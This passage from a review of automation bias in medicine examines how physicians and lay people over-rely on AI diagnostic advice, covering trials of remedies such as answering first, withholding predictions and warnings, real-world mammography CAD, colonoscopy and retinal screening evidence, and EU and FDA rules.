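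Physicians appear to resist a model's errors in some studies but not in others, partly because the studies measure this differently. Xu's physicians started with low accuracy, so it could not fall much, whereas the over-reliance rate in Chanda's study counts only physicians who were initially right. *Fool Me Once?* is in some ways the best guide to how a non-specialist in a hospital would respond, because its participants knew the task moderately well and worked with every display. Text alone made them more willing to accept mistakes. Overall, the evidence that written explanations increase deference is fairly good for lay people and suggestive for physicians. There is little evidence that these explanations help physicians catch a model's errors.

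All of these models are older than those now in use. Xu used a version of GPT-4V from March 2024, and Spitzer used GPT-4. Chanda's physicians used Llama-4 Scout, which correctly answered about 87% of the questions in the study's own benchmark, while GPT-5 with the same retrieval system answered 93%. A better model makes fewer mistakes, which considerably changes the net effect on accuracy. If Xu's classifier had been wrong in 5% of cases instead of 17%, and lay people had responded to it the same way, text would have raised their accuracy by 11.7 points and the bare prediction by 7.4.

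People may respond differently with longer use or a more accurate model. Someone who has read a hundred sound explanations in a row has less reason to examine the next one, and a more accurate model may give more convincing explanations for its rare mistakes. None of these experiments lasted long enough or used an accurate enough model to test these possibilities.

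## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance

Explanations have rarely helped physicians catch a model's mistakes, so other researchers have changed when the advice appears, whether it appears, or what they tell people about its accuracy. Such changes can reduce over-reliance just by making people ignore more advice, including advice that would have helped them.

### Answering or waiting before the advice appears

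A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think a case through. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as examples.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose an ingredient to replace with one lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system suggested replacements and gave reasons, but misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the photographs. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

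| Main carbohydrate source correctly identified | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (implied by the other rows) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

With the forcing designs, people followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time, down from 64%. They still did much worse on the photographs where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Average accuracy barely changed, which implies that the forcing designs lowered accuracy by about 5 points where the AI was right. The published figures are adjusted averages, so the last row is approximate.

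The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised accuracy on the harder task of choosing both the right ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant.

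Making professionals click for advice may be too small an obstacle to reduce over-reliance. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, 92 radiologists had to press a button to see each suggestion, and they did so in 84% of cases. They were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% of the time when it was wrong.

### Veterinary radiologists who answered first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested when to show AI advice to radiologists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with advice from an AI that combined eight neural networks. Eleven saw the advice from the start, and eight read the X-rays themselves first.

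On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, the reader-first group was right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the AI-first group. When the AI was right, the reader-first group scored 94% and the AI-first group 96%. Across all findings, the groups scored 90% and 91%, and the AI alone scored 94%. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance.

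The evidence is clearer on how the reader-first group treated the advice. After seeing the AI's output, these radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that conflicted with it. Each finding was either present or absent, so in every conflict either the radiologist or the AI was right. The overall accuracies of the radiologists and the AI imply that the AI was right in roughly two thirds of about 1,300 conflicts, so the radiologists rejected several hundred correct answers.

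A reader who sees the AI's advice from the start decides once, with both the image and the advice in view. Readers who answer before seeing the advice have to reopen a finished case and look for evidence against their own conclusion. Fogliato and colleagues connect this with the mental effort of handling interruptions and people's reluctance to reverse decisions. Readers who answer first may then anchor on their own answer, which replaces over-reliance with under-reliance when that answer is wrong.

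Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not always protect people when that advice is wrong. Rainey and colleagues had everyone answer first, yet their students lost 9.6 points of accuracy on the X-rays the AI got wrong. In the Milan mammography study and Xu's dermatology experiments, the order made little difference.

Both groups of veterinary radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, so answering first took no extra time. But the reader-first group found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the AI-first group. The order mattered least for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the reader-first group reported it 65% of the time and the AI-first group 67%, compared with 65% and 76% for less urgent findings.

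### Withholding predictions that may be wrong

Selective prediction means hiding the predictions most likely to do harm and asking the clinician to decide alone. Researchers usually evaluate it by simulation, assuming that clinicians who get no prediction will decide as they would without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025).

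The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, the condition in Jabbour's 2023 heatmap experiment. A patient could have more than one of the three possible causes, so the AI gave a separate score for each. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. In three of those six cases, the researchers had identified at least one score as potentially harmful. One group saw all the scores, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful ones.

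| Decisions affected by harmful predictions | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians still missed about 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. In acute respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be worse than giving an unnecessary one. The paper tests both AI groups against unaided clinicians but not against each other, so the improvement from 50% to 55% is uncertain.

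A withheld prediction can reassure a clinician in at least two ways. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia, she has one plausible cause and may stop looking for a second. She may also take the missing score to mean that the AI found no pneumonia, as a radiologist might when a mammogram has no marks. Jabbour and colleagues suggest similar explanations, although the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the condition was present.

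Reassurance explains only part of the result. Clinicians who took the blank as a "no" should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI, but the rate of unnecessary treatment barely changed. Clinicians always did the unaided cases first, so tiredness or haste may have contributed to the missed treatments.

Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 13 points among the rest. Experience with such systems may help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two increases was significant.

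Choosing which predictions to hide would be harder in a real system. The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A real system would have to rely on something like the model's own uncertainty. On a yes-or-no question, a well-calibrated model's predictions are right at least half the time, even when it is least certain, so the system would hide at least as many right predictions as wrong ones. It would also still show the wrong predictions that the model was confident about.

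Telling people that an image is clear may reassure them more than showing no message. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested 152 people without medical expertise, who searched mammograms for cancer with help from a program that was right two thirds of the time. Some saw a message only when the program suspected cancer, while others saw a message on every image, such as "Cancer Absent". Whether people missed a cancer depended more on the program's advice when every image had a message. People missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared on suspicious images and the others had no message. Everyone worked with the program, so the experiment can't show how many cancers they would have missed without it.

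### A traffic light based on three other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of adding a warning to a language model's advice. Each of the 72 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

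The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations, and an accuracy rating for each case with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group that saw the accuracy information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

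This is among the more encouraging results for any remedy, but the traffic light added a second opinion from three other models, so physicians may have shifted some of their trust from ChatGPT to those models. If those models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light would make the wrong advice more convincing. The trial also doesn't show how much of the effect came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure.

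The average doesn't show whether physicians became better at telling right advice from wrong or more suspicious of all advice. Suppose the warnings raised scores by 20 points on the three cases with errors and lowered them by 5 on the other three. The average gain would be 7.5 points, close to the published result. But if only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the same changes would lower the average by 2.5 points. If the warnings instead raised scores by 15 points on the cases with errors and did not change scores on the others, the average would still rise by 1.5 points at that lower error rate.

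### Asking physicians whether the AI is right

Trust calibration means adjusting one's trust in a system to match its reliability. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried to encourage it with a single question. In 2023, 20 Japanese physicians read 20 written cases, each with an AI-generated list of ten possible diagnoses, and suggested up to three diagnoses of their own. Half also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

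Participants who had to answer the question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not significant. The confidence interval ran from a loss of about 13 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so a modest benefit is possible, but there was no evidence of one in this trial.

| Physicians' judgement | Diagnosis on the list | Diagnosis not on the list |
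|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it is on the list" | 87 | 64 |
| "No, it is not" | 13 | 36 |

The physicians approved most of the lists, including nearly two thirds of those without the correct diagnosis. Their approval therefore raised the chance that a list contained the diagnosis only from 50% to 58%. Rejection was more informative, lowering the chance to 27%.

When physicians judged the list correctly, they diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. Judging the list correctly may have helped them diagnose the case, but the reverse is also possible, because a physician who already knows the diagnosis can easily check whether the list includes it.

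The question may even have encouraged trust. Physicians who had answered it later estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, while the others estimated 45%, though that difference was not significant either. The AI's actual accuracy was 50%. Sakamoto and colleagues point out that the physicians had no objective indicator of when they were trusting the AI too much, whereas in an earlier drone simulation, warnings about excessive trust improved people's performance.

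### Displayed confidence, training and feedback

A confidence figure could help people recognize when an AI's suggestion may be wrong, if they pay attention to it. In Buçinca's experiment, two designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one of them also displayed the AI's percentage confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. The two designs' results did not differ significantly.

In the veterinary study, radiologists could see the AI's confidence in every finding, but a red triangle appeared only at 60% or above. AI-first radiologists reported 20% of findings with scores of 55 to 59% and 48% of those with scores of 60 to 65%. Reader-first radiologists reported 25% and 40%. A few points of extra confidence are unlikely to explain such large increases, so the triangle itself seems to have influenced them. Adding a confidence figure while keeping the triangle may therefore change very little.

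Warnings about AI have had mixed results. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, different groups of radiologists first watched a video about AI's weaknesses, its strengths, or both. None of the videos significantly changed their diagnostic errors. However, Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on a detection program after the researchers described it as less accurate. A warning about a particular program may work better than one about AI in general, though it could also make people reject more of the program's correct advice.

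Trials provide little evidence on longer training. The physicians in the traffic-light trial had all completed at least ten hours of instruction in using language models, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a summer 2025 trial in Pakistan, compared trained physicians given wrong advice with trained physicians given error-free advice. Neither trial had an untrained group, so neither can measure the effect of the training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) piloted a lecture followed by a chatbot exercise for medical students, and describes research on such teaching as limited.

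Feedback on a model's errors would be hard to get from ordinary work. Suppose one in 200 women screened has cancer, the model misses one cancer in ten, and a radiologist reads 50 mammograms a day. The radiologist would encounter a cancer the model missed about once every 40 working days, and might not learn of it until months later. A set of training cases for radiologists, drawn from the model's known mistakes, could show dozens in an afternoon. It would also have to include plenty of correct predictions, or radiologists might learn to reject whatever the model suggested.

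### Whether the AI's result goes on record

Some over-reliance may come from worry about having to defend a disagreement with the AI. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without AI and then three times with made-up AI results. The researchers told them that the AI's results would be saved in two of these three sessions but not in the other. In one of the two sessions with saved results, boxes also marked suspicious areas.

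| Radiologists' errors where the AI was wrong | No AI | Results saved | Results deleted | Results saved, with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers not followed up | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| Healthy patients sent for follow-up | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |

Deleting the AI results significantly reduced unnecessary follow-up. The rate of missed cancers also fell, from 86.0% to 80.5%, but that could easily be chance. The analysis included only five radiologists and 12 wrong AI results, so the drop amounts to about two readings out of 40. Boxes significantly reduced missed cancers, but they always came in the last session, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

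The radiologists also knew that no patient or lawyer would see their answers. Fear of liability could have a larger effect in a hospital, and so could removing that fear. But deleting the AI's results would make it harder to investigate mistakes, including those caused by over-reliance.

### What a successful remedy would have to show

A remedy for over-reliance succeeds if physicians make fewer wrong changes after wrong advice without rejecting more correct advice. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of deciding correctly after a wrong first reading if it came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8%) than with a person (85.0%) because the AI had lower specificity.

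If a remedy improves accuracy where the advice is wrong but reduces it where the advice is right, its overall effect depends on the model's error rate, e:

change in average accuracy = e × (gain where advice is wrong) − (1 − e) × (loss where advice is right)

In Buçinca's experiment, the forcing designs raised accuracy by 19 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 where it was right, so they would lower average accuracy if the AI were wrong in fewer than about 21% of cases. For the veterinary radiologists, answering first raised accuracy by 4 points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 2 where it was right, so the break-even error rate is about 33%. These estimates are rough, but a model good enough to use in a clinic would usually be wrong less often than either rate. A hospital might still accept a small loss of average accuracy if the remedy prevented the more dangerous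 mistakes.

Because right advice is much more common than wrong advice, even a small loss of accuracy when the advice is right can outweigh the benefit of reducing over-reliance. A trial must therefore be large enough to detect a small loss. Suppose physicians are right 90% of the time when the advice is right, and a hospital wants to rule out a fall of 2 percentage points. Even if every reading were independent, a trial would need about 3,500 readings with right advice in each group to have a good chance of doing so. The traffic-light trial had at most 216 such readings in its two groups combined. The Google retinal study had roughly 6,000 readings per condition, so a trial of the necessary size is possible.

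## Evidence from clinics that use these systems

Physicians in a clinic may read images for hours and find almost nothing wrong, may face a lawsuit over a mistake, and may have used the same software for years. Studies of ordinary practice include these influences, but they usually lack a record of how the physician would have graded each image without the software. They often lack the correct answer too. For example, a woman whose mammogram looks normal doesn't get a biopsy, so researchers learn of a missed cancer only if it appears later.

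### Computer-aided detection in American mammography

Mammography has the longest record with these systems. The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for it in 1998, and two large studies later linked screening results to cancer registry data.

The first study, by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues, covered more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002, as described in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007). Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker, the program used in Alberdi's experiment. The second study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009.

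| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

At Fenton's seven facilities, the fall in specificity meant 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Sensitivity also rose, but not significantly. In Lehman's study, none of the measures in the table differed significantly between readings with and without CAD.

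False marks are a likely reason for the poor results. Lehman and colleagues estimate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic view, for every 1,000 women it would find about one extra cancer and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists who take many of those marks seriously will recall more healthy women, as those in Fenton's study did. If they get used to dismissing marks, as the radiologists in Lehman's study may have done, they avoid the extra recalls but risk dismissing marks on real cancers.

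### Software, readers or case mix?

Critics of the 2007 study argued that its software was outdated and that its radiologists were still learning to use it. According to Ridley, Fenton replied that the facilities had used CAD for 18 months on average, and that leaving out the first three months barely changed the results. Lehman's study covered later years and digital images, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Newer equipment may explain why specificity no longer fell, but Lehman's study still found no clear benefit from CAD.

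Others blamed differences between the facilities. According to Diagnostic Imaging, Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, said the radiologists with CAD were generally more experienced. In Ridley's article, the radiologist Stamatia Destounis says they were less experienced, and the study's figures support her. Such differences matter when comparing the seven facilities with the other 36, but much less when comparing the seven before and after CAD, because their patients and radiologists changed little.

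The radiologists may also have misused the software. They are supposed to finish their own reading before checking CAD, but Carl D'Orsi, who co-wrote the 2007 study, had heard of colleagues checking it first. Fenton suspected that some radiologists noticed a suspicious area but decided not to recall the patient because CAD had not marked it.

Lehman's study gives this explanation some support. Among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. That fits the laboratory finding that readers miss more of the cancers that software leaves unmarked. But at the study's average cancer rate, these radiologists' unaided readings would have included only about 230 cancers, so the 6.3-point difference amounts to about 15 cancers. The radiologists may also have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms, and Lehman and colleagues advise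 caution about this subgroup result.

Nishikawa raised a more basic objection in a conference talk (AuntMinnie, 2011). He argued that CAD cannot permanently raise the number of cancers that screening finds. Suppose 100 new cancers appear each year, and radiologists find 80 of them that year and the other 20 a year later, so they find 100 cancers every year. If CAD halves the misses, they find 110 in its first year (90 new and 20 old) but 100 in each later year (90 new and 10 old). Ten women a year get an earlier diagnosis, but after the first year the detection rate is the same as before CAD.

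The same problem partly affects sensitivity. Lehman's team followed each woman for a year or until her next screening, whichever came first, so a cancer missed at one screening and found at the next did not count as a miss. A benefit from earlier detection could therefore go unnoticed. Nishikawa recommended comparing the size and stage of tumours instead. In Fenton's data, ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, rose from 28% to 37% of detected cancers. It is unclear whether this helped women, because some of these tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm.

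Nishikawa's argument doesn't explain the additional false alarms or the lower sensitivity of Lehman's 107 radiologists. These most likely occurred because the software marked too much and radiologists sometimes gave the wrong weight to its marks or their absence. Neither study recorded radiologists' answers before they saw the marks, so neither can measure how often they misjudged them.

CAD did better when it replaced a second radiologist. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial with 31,057 women, one reader using CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers found 87.7%. The single reader recalled slightly more women for further tests.

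### Google's retinal system in Thai clinics

In Thailand, Google's retinal system often failed to give an output, which left staff with nothing to over-rely on in those cases. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (2020), Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed staff at 11 clinics. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and, before the system was introduced, often waited weeks for a distant specialist to grade the images. The system was meant to grade them immediately.

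The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics could not darken the room where nurses took the photographs. The nurses were frustrated when the system rejected images they thought they could read themselves, because they then had to retake the photograph or send the patient to a specialist. Slow internet connections also caused delays. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened from about 200 to 100.

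The quality threshold protects patients from unreliable grades, but rejected photographs can affect many of them. If each patient needs one usable photograph of each eye, a 21% rejection rate affects between 21% and 38% of patients, depending on how often both of a patient's photographs fail. Without retakes, poor photographs could easily lead to more referrals than retinopathy does.

Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study of the system because a referral could mean a long trip to a hospital. This is disuse if those patients would have benefited, but the nurses were worried about the journey rather than the model's accuracy, so a better explanation of the grade wouldn't have helped. The study is evidence about workflow and disuse, not automation bias, because it did not measure whether nurses accepted wrong grades.

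### Unassisted colonoscopies after AI arrived

Doctors who regularly work with AI might also perform differently when it is switched off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

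In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

It is harder to tell whether the doctors lost skill. The study compares different patients in different months, and Sánchez considers such before-and-after evidence open to confounding. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. If the doctors were that much busier, they may have had less time to search.

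The AI-assisted procedures add to the doubt because their detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the centres achieved before they had AI. In the two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, AI raised the rate by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If AI helped at all in Poland, something else seems to have lowered detection after its introduction, such as a change in patients or a heavier workload. Loss of skill could also have contributed, but the data don't distinguish it from these other possible causes.

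Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They might more easily have changed a habit, for instance by searching less carefully because AI would often be there to help. Following the same doctors after the AI was withdrawn could help distinguish these explanations, since a habit should recover sooner than a lost skill. Either problem is separate from automation bias, because a doctor working without AI has no AI output to follow.

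### Better results in Swedish and German screening

Newer AI systems have done much better in breast screening than CAD did. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, the AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and also helped with detection.

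According to Sánchez, screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group, and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers (cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round) per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, so AuntMinnie's headline has the result backwards. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

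The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Later screening would presumably have found most of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm, which is known as overdiagnosis. MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

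*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, January 2025) reports similar results from PRAIM, a German study. It followed 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had AI-supported screening. Radiologists detected cancer in 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 without, and the recall rate was no higher with AI. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

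PRAIM's software labelled examinations that it classified as clearly normal. It also had a reader-first "safety net", an alert that appeared only after a radiologist had called an examination normal that the software rated highly suspicious. The alert appeared in 3,959 examinations, and radiologists accepted it in 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses amount to about 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group and account for most of the difference in detection between the groups, although the second radiologist might have found some of the cancers anyway.

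Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had labelled normal, so they did not always defer to it. Counting the other cancers they missed, either in those examinations or among the alerts they dismissed, requires knowing which women later developed symptoms. The researchers quoted in CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* leave interval cancers and later stage at diagnosis to follow-up studies.

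### How a better programme can still hide over-reliance

These results can be consistent with the Nottingham experiment, in which readers' sensitivity fell by 32 points on cancers that the AI had missed. If 1,000 women with cancer come for screening and the AI marks the cancer in 900 of them, that drop would apply only to the other 100.

| Cancers found | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer that the AI marks (900 women) | 702 | 774 |
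| Cancer that the AI doesn't mark (100 women) | 48 | 16 |
| All 1,000 women | 750 | 790 |

With the AI, sensitivity rises from 75% to 79%, and missed cancers fall from 250 to 210. But radiologists now miss 84 of the 100 cancers the AI doesn't mark, and would have missed 52 of those 100 without it. They therefore miss at least 32 of the 48 cancers they would have found in this group, or two thirds. The programme's records show only the overall improvement, and nobody can tell from them which of the 84 missed cancers radiologists would have found without the AI.

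MASAI's protocol could make some of these errors more likely. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the examination may go to a single radiologist, who sees the reassuring score and has no second reader to catch a mistake. The lower number of interval cancers suggests that the protocol's benefits at least made up for such errors, though some may still have occurred.

Researchers could look for them in a randomised trial by running the AI on the standard group's mammograms without showing anyone the output, and comparing how often radiologists in each group found the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. If the AI missed one in ten cancers, a trial the size of MASAI would have about 40 such cancers in each group. That is enough to detect a fall as large as the one in the table, but probably not one half that size.

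### What European and American rules require

The EU's AI Act is unusual among binding laws in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly, override it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

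Most of these duties do not apply yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices.

The Act gives duties to the designers and managers who introduce automation as well as to the people who operate it, so it addresses part of what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse. Its weakest part is its reliance on awareness, since videos about AI's weaknesses did not significantly change radiologists' errors in the mammography experiment described earlier. Authority to override the AI may help more, but only if radiologists also have time to look at the image properly.

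The US FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains which programs count as medical devices. The 2022 version warns that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or when the user has little time. A January 2026 revision relaxed the agency's approach to single recommendations when only one option is clinically appropriate. To stay outside device regulation, software must still let clinicians review the basis for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on the advice.

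That exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so mammography and retinal systems are devices. The FDA can examine how physicians perform with them before the systems are sold. But the guidance is not binding, and it places no duty on a hospital manager who buys an approved system and then gives physicians less time for each reading.

Decisions made after a system is approved can matter a great deal, as they did with CAD. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. Lehman and colleagues estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year. Paying for each use without checking whether radiologists read better comes close to abuse in the 1997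 sense, though Congress and insurers made the decision, rather than designers or hospital managers. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a 2015 commentary on Lehman's results, Fenton asked Congress to end the payments and to hold back broad investment in new medical technology until large studies had shown that it works in practice.
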